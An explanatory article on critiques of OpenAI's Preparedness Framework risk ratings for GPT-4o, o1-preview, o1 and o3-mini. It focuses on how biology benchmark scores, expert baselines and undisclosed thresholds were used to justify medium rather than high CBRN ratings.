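# Critiques of OpenAI's Preparedness Risk Ratings for o1, o3 and GPT-5

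## OpenAI's risk ratings and what each one decided

OpenAI rates its most capable AI models on how much each could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The rating appears in the model's system card, a report on safety tests that OpenAI publishes alongside a new model. A voluntary policy called the Preparedness Framework defines the rating scale and what OpenAI has to do at each level. OpenAI issued a beta version in December 2023 and a rewritten Version 2 in April 2025.

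OpenAI, not a regulator, assigns these ratings. Its staff run the tests, an internal panel recommends a rating, and the company's leadership decides, so outsiders who want to check the result have little to go on except the system card. From 2024, several analysts argued that the cards gave ratings and test scores but omitted essential information, the scores that would have led to a different rating. The argument took shape over o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It continued over a successor, o3, and changed in August 2025, when OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution.

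### The December 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals with catastrophic risk, which the company defines as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. OpenAI chose four categories to track:

- Cybersecurity: use of the model to attack computer systems.
- CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: help with creating such weapons.
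- Persuasion: the power of the model's output to change what people believe or do.
- Model autonomy: the ability to act without supervision, up to acquiring resources, copying itself or doing AI research.

OpenAI committed to rating each model twice in every category, as low, medium, high or critical. The pre-mitigation rating describes the model before OpenAI adds safeguards. For this rating, OpenAI planned to test versions specially trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst case it knew of. The post-mitigation rating describes the model with its safeguards in place, such as training to refuse dangerous requests or a restriction to trusted customers. A model that knows a lot of weapons-relevant biology but reliably refuses to share it might rate high before mitigations and medium after.

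A pre-mitigation rating of high required OpenAI to tighten security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. If a model was rated critical before mitigations, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

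Low and medium ratings had the same consequences under these rules, including for release. OpenAI had so many grades to get early warning, so that it would have time to prepare as a model moved up the scale. It dropped both the low and medium levels in the 2025 rewrite.

The Preparedness team, which had four people at launch according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, ran the tests and reported monthly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel with members from across the company, reviewed the evidence and recommended a rating. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it. The advisory group could not block anything, because leadership could decide without it. Zvi Mowshowitz disliked this arrangement in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early and mostly welcoming commentary, and proposed that a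 risky release should require all four parties to agree.

### From helping experts to helping beginners

Most of the later dispute concerned biology, which falls under CBRN. The levels there, in plain words, and the rule that went with each:

| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI's rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as a textbook or a search engine | Nothing extra |
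| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help toward creating a known threat | Nothing extra |
| High | Enables someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a known threat; or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards bring the rating down to medium |
| Critical | Enables anyone at all to create a known threat; or enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one; or, with the right equipment attached, does the whole job without a person | No further development until safeguards bring the rating down to high |

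The step from medium to high mattered most, partly because OpenAI's rules let it release a medium-rated model as it was but required working safeguards before it released a high-rated one.

The other reason is that people who once took a biology course far outnumber experts. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts adds limited risk, because they already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. It wrote that putting a weapon within reach of the larger group would greatly increase access and call for "drastic action", especially in biology and chemistry, where the material requirements are lower than in nuclear work.

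The wording of the two levels is close, though, and both use the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance". They differ in whom the model helps, and in whether it adds to an ability that person already had or supplies one that was missing. OpenAI put no number on "meaningfully", and did not explain how a tester would establish that a beginner had become able to make a weapon. Mowshowitz called the CBRN levels "a bit of a mess" and saw little difference between high and critical either, arguing that a few billion people could probably get through an introductory course in six months with an AI tutor and a digital textbook.

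### A scorecard with blanks in it

OpenAI described its levels from medium upward as "speculative" and left the details of its tests to the scorecard, the part of the framework meant to record current ratings in every category. In December 2023 the scorecard was only a template with invented ratings, such as medium for persuasion before mitigations and low after. It listed test results that might support each rating, with letters in place of numbers. Version 2 has Capabilities Reports instead of the scorecard, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

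Under the low rating for CBRN, for example, professionals with biology doctorates do no better on a written task with GPT and a search engine than with the search engine alone ("X% vs X%"). The template has a matching line for undergraduates with some biology coursework. Under the low rating for cybersecurity, the model does significantly worse than a human baseline on a multiple-choice test ("X% vs Y%"), and security professionals find "<X%" more bugs with the model's help.

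That last entry, "<X%", has a place for a limit, whereas "X% vs Y%" has places for two results, the model's and the humans'. A result below the limit fits a low rating and a result above it does not, so a reader of the finished scorecard would know what score would have changed the rating. OpenAI stressed that every specific in the template was illustrative, so it never strictly promised to publish such limits, but its sample scorecard included them.

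### How a test can rule a capability out

AI developers can't stage the events they fear, so they test models on easier substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions in AI testing, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks related to that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. According to the paper, this procedure implicitly assumes that a model which fails the proxies probably lacks the dangerous capability. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, similarly observed in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that the companies were implicitly relying on low scores to justify safety.

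The reasoning works when the test is clearly easier than the real task, as it usually is in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it, especially for people without relevant expertise. A model that cannot answer the questions is therefore unlikely to coach a beginner through the work. A test used this way is called a rule-out evaluation.

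In an invented example, twenty working biologists take a test of 100 written questions about why laboratory procedures fail, and their median score is 60. The company announces beforehand that it will treat any model scoring under 40 as lacking the dangerous ability, a threshold known as a rule-out criterion. Model A scores 15, so the company can reasonably stop worrying about it. Model B scores 75, so the test can't rule out the ability, but the score doesn't show that B could get a beginner through months of laboratory work.

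Some made-up probabilities show how lopsided this is. Suppose the company thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would score 40 or more 95% of the time. A harmless one would do so 40% of the time, because the questions are so much easier than the real task. Then:

- If the model scores under 40, the chance that it is dangerous falls to (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 0.9%.
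- If it scores 40 or more, the chance rises to (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 21%.

So a failure nearly settles the matter, and a pass leaves "harmless" as the likelier answer by a wide margin.

Suppose a third model scores 50 and there is no announced criterion. The company can point out that this is below the biologists' 60, and a critic can point out that it is well above a beginner's score. Both are right, so they can't settle the disagreement from the published score alone.

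In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti, who later wrote a detailed analysis of the biology rating for o1-preview, worried that a developer's model could become dangerous before any test result was strong enough to justify an expensive response. As models pass the easy tests, companies write harder ones, but each new pass can still be dismissed as only a test result. Righetti proposed agreeing in advance on tests realistic enough that passing them would clearly justify action. The hypothetical gold standard was a randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Righetti admitted that even this trial would leave the cut-off unsettled, since people could disagree about whether a 5% success rate was alarming enough or whether it would take 50%.

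### What goes into a score

The biologists' median of 60 in the invented test is an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. Expert baselines can also be computed in other ways. The same twenty people might have a 90th-percentile score of 78, and a consensus score of 85 if they pooled their answers. A model that scores 70 is above the median but below the other two, so "below the expert baseline" is ambiguous unless the baseline is specified.

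A low score is also weak evidence of safety if the testers did too little elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. If poor elicitation meant that a dangerous model reached 40 only half the time, a score below 40 in the example above would lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 8.5%, which hardly justifies running the test. METR (2024) gave a practical reason for thorough elicitation, which is that users may try many ways of getting more out of a model once it is in wide use. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* credits OpenAI as the only company to have committed to testing specially trained versions, but found limited evidence that it had followed through.

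Refusals can also lower a score, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens is marked wrong even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore also tests a helpful-only model, an internal version trained not to refuse.

All of these measure the model on its own, whereas uplift measures how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they already had. OpenAI published a worked example, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on January 31, 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered without refusing. Outside specialists graded the written answers for accuracy on a ten-point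 scale without knowing who had used the model.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects, so this is weak evidence of no effect. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Righetti noted that OpenAI had chosen the cut-off of 8 fairly arbitrarily. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty and called for research into what size of effect would count as a meaningful increase in risk. Six weeks earlier, it had defined its medium and high risk levels by whether the model's help was meaningful.

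### The first real scorecard

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024. The announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), said the model did not score above medium in any of the four categories, but gave no results or individual category ratings. In late July, OpenAI added a short "Risk Scorecard" to its GPT-4o page, which gave only an overall rating of medium, both before and after mitigations.

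Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, had been objecting for some time that OpenAI was taking public credit for following its framework without having published the rating it had promised for each category. He also suspected that the vague phrasing meant OpenAI had not decided between low and medium in some categories.

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on August 8, nearly three months after releasing the model. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating persuasion "borderline medium" and every other category low. GPT-4o was rated medium overall because the highest category sets the overall rating.

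The evidence behind the four ratings was uneven. In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 hacking-competition challenges, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In autonomy, it scored 0% across 100 trials of tasks such as setting up another AI model on a rented server. Scores this low are the kind of evidence needed to rule out a dangerous capability, and readers can accept them without knowing the cut-off.

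For persuasion, OpenAI did mention "pre-registered thresholds", or cut-offs fixed before the study, though the card does not give their values. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which OpenAI judged enough to put the text version marginally into medium. OpenAI rated the voice version low. Its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with people.

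OpenAI explained the biology rating the least of the four. Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version that did not refuse, and OpenAI showed the pass rates in a chart. On a separate automated test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is seldom written down, the model scored 69% when OpenAI took its consensus answer over ten attempts. The card gives no expert baseline or criterion for that score. It is not an obvious failure, and readers cannot tell from the card whether 80% or 95% would have changed the rating.

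Stein-Perlman (2024), in a post titled *GPT-4o System Card*, welcomed the card's publication but read its biology chart as showing that GPT-4o clearly boosted its users, which OpenAI's text never states. That is hard to reconcile with a low rating, which by definition means the model helps no more than existing resources do. The rating made little practical difference at the time, because OpenAI could also have released GPT-4o with a medium rating in biology. Stein-Perlman wrote that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all". The boundary between medium and high did have consequences, but OpenAI had not published a test score that would mark it.

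## The "medium" biological rating of o1-preview, September 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, along with a smaller model, o1-mini. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) rated both models medium for CBRN risk. Five weeks earlier, it had rated GPT-4o low in the same category.

A medium rating required nothing extra of OpenAI, whereas a high one would have delayed the release, so its explanation for not rating the models high mattered most in practice. OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which matched its definition of medium. It called this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It said the models would not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because "creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".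 The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* gave the same reasoning without the biology scores behind it.

### Help for experts

OpenAI focused on biology because it thought the barriers to entry were lower there than in other areas of catastrophic risk. For the tests of whether the models could help experts, it reported results from the pre-mitigation versions.

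OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens in national-security work, wrote long-form questions covering five stages of making a biological threat. o1-preview did well on four stages, often scoring far above GPT-4o, and badly on the fifth. A copy of o1-preview graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgment.

OpenAI also asked 44 biologists to compare model answers with human ones, and collected 5,575 comparisons across all its models. OpenAI took the human answers from the three best written by experts with internet access during the GPT-4o tests. The biologists preferred o1-preview's answers 72% of the time for accuracy and 74% for how easily someone could carry them out in a laboratory. They preferred GPT-4o's answers for accuracy about half the time.

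Six biology experts then spent a week answering the long questions with access to o1-preview. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. The experts also complained about invented citations and about its handling of very long protocols. OpenAI listed this test as a comparison of experts with and without the model, but it published only the survey answers and no scores for either condition.

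This is decent evidence for a medium rating, which requires only that experts get meaningfully better help. Results from three different methods suggested that they do. OpenAI also gave the released versions the same rating as the unrestricted ones, "to err on the side of caution", although the released versions consistently refused to answer questions about certain stages.

None of this evidence concerns beginners. The closest evidence is in an appendix, where OpenAI summarized outside scientists' tests of the model on laboratory work. The scientists judged o1-preview significantly better than existing models at proposing biological protocols "comprehensive enough for novices". They also found that it could not design DNA constructs without outside tools, and that its chemistry protocols left out serious safety hazards. OpenAI did not mention the comment about novices when it explained the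 rating.

### Three written tests in place of laboratory work

OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests to assess hands-on laboratory skill. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, published on the blog *Planned Obsolescence* on November 21, 2024, Luca Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it. A test would support OpenAI's claim only if it met both conditions, and Righetti found that none of the three did.

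Righetti wrote in a personal capacity but worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had paid for two of the three tests, and disclosed this in the footnotes. Ajeya Cotra, who edited the blog, had investigated the grant, as *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* disclosed in August. The analysis does not obviously serve Open Philanthropy's interests, since one of its main complaints is that a test Open Philanthropy paid for may have little to do with biological weapons.

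OpenAI's scores are below, with the expert scores that Righetti took from the creators of two of the tests:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, pre-mitigation | o1-preview, near-final release version | o1-preview, final | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% | About 79%, with the internet |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | Not published | Not published |
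| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | Not published | About 60%, with specialized software |

Righetti described the scores of 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% as those of a near-final model. OpenAI's charts show them for the pre-mitigation version, and the near-final version scored slightly lower on all three tests. The difference doesn't affect the argument much, though the near-final version showed no improvement over GPT-4o on the Gryphon test.

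ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI for science. Each question presents a laboratory protocol with an error or a missing detail and asks for the fix. Righetti thought the test was somewhat harder than a textbook exam but still easy compared with real laboratory work, partly because the questions are multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that o1-preview couldn't coach a novice.

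OpenAI's chart shows o1-preview scoring in the mid-seventies, based on its consensus answer over 32 attempts. The final model's 81% appears only in the accompanying text, and OpenAI printed no human score next to either figure. FutureHouse had published one, about 79% for experts who could look things up online. With 108 questions, the two-point gap is about two questions, so o1-preview did as well as the experts. Righetti added that OpenAI had not made clear whether the model could search the web, as the experts could. If it could not, a novice who checked its answers online might score even higher.

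In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published three weeks before o1-preview, Righetti had used this same kind of test as an example of a result that could reasonably reassure a company. Models at the time scored well below PhD biologists on FutureHouse's troubleshooting questions. Righetti then asked readers to suppose that a model passed the test "next year".

The Gryphon test is more closely related to biological weapons. OpenAI described two kinds of question. Some require knowledge that people outside the field could get only by tracking down researchers who had written papers or by knowing people who work in it. The others are about problems that only people who have tried the protocol know how to solve. Neither OpenAI nor Gryphon published sample questions, so Righetti could say only that the test seemed harder than ProtocolQA and that a clear failure could be decent evidence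 that a model would not help novices.

It is impossible to tell whether o1-preview failed. OpenAI introduced the test by asking whether models can answer "as well as experts", but gave no expert score. It also didn't say how many options each question had, so readers can't calculate what score guessing would produce. Righetti pointed out that experts may not do very well on tests like this, since written tests often contain bad questions. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a popular graduate-level science test, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions have similar flaws, a score of 69% could already be expert level. An average can also hide large differences between pathogens, and a model that is strong on one and weak on another might still be dangerous.

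OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on this test. Righetti thought the rise from GPT-4o's 66.7% to o1-preview's 69.1% looked pretty trivial. The August card supports Righetti, because it gave GPT-4o 69% on what appears to be the same test, using ten attempts per question rather than 32. The improvement OpenAI reported is therefore about as large as the difference between its two measurements of GPT-4o.

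OpenAI's description of the test is also in tension with its conclusion about laboratory skill. If only people who have tried a protocol know the answers, a model that gets two thirds of them right has learned much of what those people know. Alternatively, the questions may be easier to guess than OpenAI thought, but then the test is a weak measure of practical knowledge and can't support a claim in either direction.

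**Cloning Scenarios**, also from LAB-Bench, is about molecular cloning, a standard technique for copying and joining pieces of DNA. Each question describes a multi-step experiment and asks about its outcome. Experts with specialized software take 10 minutes to an hour per question and get about 60% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is the one test on which o1-preview was clearly behind the experts. It scored 39.4%, or 13 correct answers out of 33, while experts would get about 20 and a guesser about 7. A rough 95% interval runs from 25% to 56%, so even with this few questions, the model is unlikely to have been at expert level. FutureHouse also believed its experts could have scored higher if they had tried harder, which would widen the gap.

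Righetti said the test had 41 questions and found it odd that four of OpenAI's five scores were exactly 39.4%, suggesting the measurement might be flawed. OpenAI's card and a government test from November 2024 both give the number of questions as 33. With 33 questions, each is worth about three percentage points, so ties are less surprising, though four identical scores are still a coincidence.

### Why the one clear gap may not count

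A rule-out evaluation has to be easier than the real task, and Cloning Scenarios may be harder. FutureHouse designed it to find out whether models can assist professional biologists with new research. Its questions are deliberately tricky and require keeping track of every detail of an experiment. Righetti noted that the work behind some biological threats might be simpler, and that some threats don't involve cloning at all. The test also has little to do with troubleshooting or handling equipment, the skills OpenAI's argument depended on, so a model that fails it may still be able to help someone with those tasks.

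The test also didn't measure what a novice could do with o1-preview's help. The model had to solve each problem in one go, whereas a person working with it could split the problem into parts, check the intermediate results, or ask how to use the software. Righetti had some evidence that this matters from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. Novices answered 20–30% of the long biology questions correctly with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, but in the September card, GPT-4o on its own scored close to zero on long biology questions. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two cards, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that a model's solo score can badly understate what a person could do with it.

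In *LABBench2*, a successor to LAB-Bench from several of the same researchers, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) reported that later models had passed human level on Cloning Scenarios. They repeated their earlier caveats about how they measured the human score, and described the multiple-choice format as a concession to ease grading. A company that had relied only on Cloning Scenarios to show what its models could not do would eventually have lost that evidence, and would have learned little about whether novices could use the models to do laboratory work.

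### The laboratory study, the tools and the forecast

OpenAI was already planning a more direct test. In July 2024, it announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, of how models such as GPT-4o could use vision and voice to help people with physical laboratory tasks. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI Teams with Los Alamos for Frontier Model Research* (2024), the first experiment would use AI to help someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology. Whether AI can help such a person is close to the question that separates a medium rating from a high one.

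OpenAI released o1-preview before the Los Alamos study was ready and shared no preliminary results. It wrote that it was still developing the evaluations with Los Alamos and had used the two LAB-Bench tests as "an early indicator". Los Alamos researchers published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* fifteen months later, in December 2025. OpenAI had given them access to ChatGPT and o1 for the study.

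OpenAI also tested o1-preview on Cloning Scenarios without the specialized DNA software that FutureHouse's experts had used. At that time OpenAI didn't let users connect o1 models to such software, but it had said it intended to. Righetti found no sign that it would repeat the test before allowing this. OpenAI also stated that the card's evaluations applied to the whole o1 family, which Righetti read as a possible sign that later versions would be released on the basis of the same results.

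US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested a new Anthropic model before its release and used o1-preview for comparison. The American institute gave the models a programming environment with DNA-analysis packages. This significantly improved o1-preview's answers to questions about DNA and protein sequences but had no clear effect on its answers about cloning. The result counts in OpenAI's favor, but the institutes had adapted their setup mainly to Anthropic's models, so o1-preview may have been capable of better results.

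Righetti suspected the same thing for a different reason. On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview scored no higher than GPT-4o and apparently lower than some older models, including an earlier Claude 3.5 model that scored about 50%. It is odd for a stronger reasoning model to do worse on questions that require tracking many steps, so better prompting may have raised the score. There was a precedent in cybersecurity, where a Google team connected GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to debugging tools months after its release and raised its scores on a hacking benchmark from 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task.

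A developer can allow for this by forecasting how much better a model will do as people learn to use it. Righetti gave the example of Anthropic, which found that its Claude 3 model triggered none of its harder CBRN tests but estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. The forecast was about crossing a warning line that would require Anthropic to build harder tests, not the level that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI made no comparable forecast for o1-preview.

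OpenAI's own figures show why one would have been useful. Between the near-final and final versions, the model's success rate on high-school hacking challenges rose from 26.7% to 43.0%, its score on a test of fixing real software problems from 28.4% to 41.4%, and its ProtocolQA score from 73.1% to 81%. In its overview, OpenAI described the changes as slight, and it said the software result did not affect the rating. METR had a similar problem when it tested the models' ability to act autonomously. It reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, partly because small changes to the setup had produced substantial gains.

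### What the analysis can and cannot show

Righetti concluded that the published tests didn't settle whether o1-preview was a high-risk model, and that OpenAI might not know either. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Harmless models can also pass easy tests, so o1-preview's ProtocolQA result removes one reason to think the model is safe but is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

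US AISI and UK AISI took a similar view of multiple-choice tests. They wrote that these tests give a useful preliminary indication when they show that a model falls far short of trained experts. Once a model reaches expert level, they said, more evidence is needed, and they suggested studies of people doing practical laboratory tasks with AI help. By that standard, work like the Los Alamos study could support a medium rating, but ProtocolQA could not.

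A good argument on OpenAI's side is that an AI that can diagnose an expert's failed experiment may be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, can't describe what went wrong and lacks the manual skill to follow the advice. Righetti had made this point in August, noting that even measuring tiny volumes of liquid can take months to learn from experienced scientists. Some readers thought this was less of a barrier. One, who had learned to use a pipette in high school, considered basic bench skill a weak safeguard.

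If OpenAI rated the models below high because they "cannot replace" hands-on skill, it could give the same reason for any system that only produces text, however well it scores. Then no result on the three tests would have changed the rating, and OpenAI had no need to run them for this purpose. But the framework's definition of high allows for a model that teaches the skill. If the test results help show whether a model can do that, readers need to know which scores would have counted against OpenAI's conclusion.

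OpenAI apparently had such scores. It wrote in the card that its Preparedness team uses "indicators" to map test results to risk levels, and that the Safety Advisory Group looks more closely when a result meets or nears an indicator threshold. It did not publish the thresholds or say whether 81% on ProtocolQA had come near one.

Later evidence still suggests that OpenAI was probably right about o1-preview. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all newer than o1-preview. The groups' results did not differ significantly. Among those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of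 tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them, or about four people against five. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect on completion. It is still better evidence about novices than any of OpenAI's three tests, though OpenAI could not have known the result in September 2024.

### When similar tests disagree

Righetti also looked at BioLP-bench, a test that OpenAI had not used. It measures how well models understand laboratory protocols, so it should give results similar to ProtocolQA. GPT-4o scored 17%, while o1-preview scored 36%, again roughly matching human experts, whose score was estimated at 38%.

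Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, replied in the comments that the two tests were in fact highly inconsistent. On ProtocolQA, an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and GPT-4o scored 53%, but on BioLP-bench they scored 7.1% and 17%. Ivanov concluded that the tests might not measure what their makers think they measure, and wrote that no one knew what caused the difference.

Righetti was less worried because o1-preview scored about the same as experts on both benchmarks. Experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, and o1-preview scored 81% and 36%, so BioLP-bench could just be about twice as hard. Ivanov answered that the two groups of experts weren't equivalent. A limited budget had restricted BioLP-bench to graduate students, while FutureHouse had used scientists with doctorates for ProtocolQA, so matching the humans on BioLP-bench is a lower bar.

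Ivanov's objection makes it harder to use either test to set a cut-off. If a company had announced that any model more than 20 points below experts on ProtocolQA lacked the dangerous ability, it would have cleared both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which scored only slightly higher than Claude. It would have cleared both on BioLP-bench too, although GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on that test. The choice of test would have made little difference to the verdict that year, but a large difference to how close each model seemed to the cut-off.

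Righetti acknowledged that these objections were possible only because OpenAI had published so much, and respected the Preparedness team for it. Righetti noted that other companies published much less about their methods, which made their safety claims much harder to check. Righetti also welcomed the decision to raise the rating to medium and the planned laboratory study. OpenAI later tested the full version of o1 separately and published a new card for it in December 2024.

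## The full o1 and o3-mini, December 2024 to January 2025

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on December 5, 2024, with a new system card. OpenAI gave the model the same four ratings as o1-preview but ran more tests and published more biology scores for human experts.

| Category | Rating | Main results | OpenAI's reason for not rating it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Biologists preferred answers from a version without safety training to experts' answers 75% of the time for accuracy | Making a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace |
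| Persuasion | Medium | More persuasive than about 80–90% of human replies on a debate forum | It does not outperform top human writers |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 46% of high-school hacking challenges, 13% of college ones and 13% of professional ones | It does not "sufficiently advance" real-world hacking |
| Model autonomy | Low | Fixed 40.9% of a set of real software problems and completed none of the main agent tasks | It does not sufficiently advance the ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources |

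OpenAI's reasons for the two low ratings do little more than restate them. It said o1 did not advance hacking "sufficiently" but did not say how much would have been sufficient. In September, OpenAI had reported that the final o1-preview solved none of the college-level hacking challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones. In December it reported 25% and 16% for the same model, explaining that it had updated its method and that the results differed "slightly". The college-level set is much smaller than the professional one, so a few extra solutions could account for much of the increase in that score. OpenAI rated o1-preview low both times, and readers can't tell whether 25% was close to the threshold for medium.

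For some threats, OpenAI asked specialists to apply the rating scale themselves instead of converting test scores into ratings. Experts from Signature Science, an organization that does national-security work in the life sciences, used a version of o1 without safety training to go through 34 scenarios about designing new chemical and biological threats. They rated 22 scenarios medium, 12 low and none high. This is useful evidence about one route to a high rating, in which a model helps an expert develop a new threat.

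OpenAI did much the same for nuclear and radiological weapons, with nine specialists and 42 conversations. The specialists first rated four conversations high, and OpenAI sent those to other experts, who lowered all four. In January, OpenAI (2025) repeated the exercise with o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, and reviewers lowered all eight initial high ratings among 123 conversations. OpenAI did not describe a second review of conversations first rated low or medium, so the review it described could only lower ratings.

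### Scores for human experts

None of those exercises involved beginners. OpenAI repeated its September argument about laboratory skills in the same words but changed the written tests supporting it. It dropped Cloning Scenarios, the only test that o1-preview had clearly failed. It also replaced the multiple-choice ProtocolQA with a written-answer version, and added BioLP-bench and 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

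The table combines the December results with those from the o3-mini card eight weeks later, which included some further baselines.

| Test | OpenAI's models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | o1-preview 69.1% (in September); o3-mini 68% without safety training | Median 57%; 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | o3-mini 23%, with o1 and o1-preview similar | Median 42%; consensus 57% in December, 54% in January |
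| BioLP-bench, short answers | o1 33–34%; o1-preview 36%; o3-mini level with the experts | Average 38.4% |
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | o1 59%; o3-mini 53% | No figure, but OpenAI placed all the models above the human average |

The Gryphon baselines provide the context readers lacked in September for o1-preview's score of 69.1%. That score is 12 points above the median expert's, 11 points below the experts' consensus, and above the 80th percentile of experts. Righetti had suspected that a score in this range could already be expert level, and by most definitions it was. GPT-4o's 66.7% is also above the 80th percentile, although OpenAI had rated that model low risk in biology.

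OpenAI reported in December that no model had beaten the expert consensus and that every model had beaten the median expert. Both statements are true, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether the models would help beginners. Using the consensus is defensible because OpenAI took each model's most common answer over 32 attempts, which is also a kind of pooling. But a beginner with a failed experiment would normally be glad to have one typical expert to ask, and a model that beats the median expert on these questions may be able to fill that role. The Gryphon test therefore can't support the claim that the models would not help beginners, though it doesn't show that they would.

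OpenAI's best evidence came from ProtocolQA. o1-preview had matched experts on the multiple-choice version, but when OpenAI removed the answer options from the same questions, its models scored about half the median of 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. The models fell clearly short on a written test that is still easier than real laboratory work, so the result does better on Righetti's two questions than any of the September tests.

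Some of the drop may come from the scoring, though. OpenAI scored single attempts on the new version but had used the consensus of 32 attempts on the old one. It also didn't announce what score would stop being reassuring. If a later model scored 35%, which is below the median expert but much better than o1, OpenAI could call that either a failure or a warning.

On BioLP-bench the models were within a few points of the human baseline, though that baseline came from graduate students. OpenAI said in January that ProtocolQA was more diverse and better verified than BioLP-bench. Still, on the four tests in the table, the models were ahead of typical experts on two, close to them on one and clearly behind on one. OpenAI's explanation of the rating didn't mention these mixed results. In January it changed one word of that explanation, writing that the models cannot "yet" replace laboratory skills.

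### Which version OpenAI tested

Some of the December results looked weak for a new flagship model. With ten attempts, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of a set of data-science competitions, while the released, safety-trained version of o1 did so in about 24%. Its scores on hacking challenges and software problems were also no better than o1-preview's. The analyst Dylan Patel said that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks.

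An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of these benchmarks on the version it released. According to roon, the Preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint, saved before training ended, that was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

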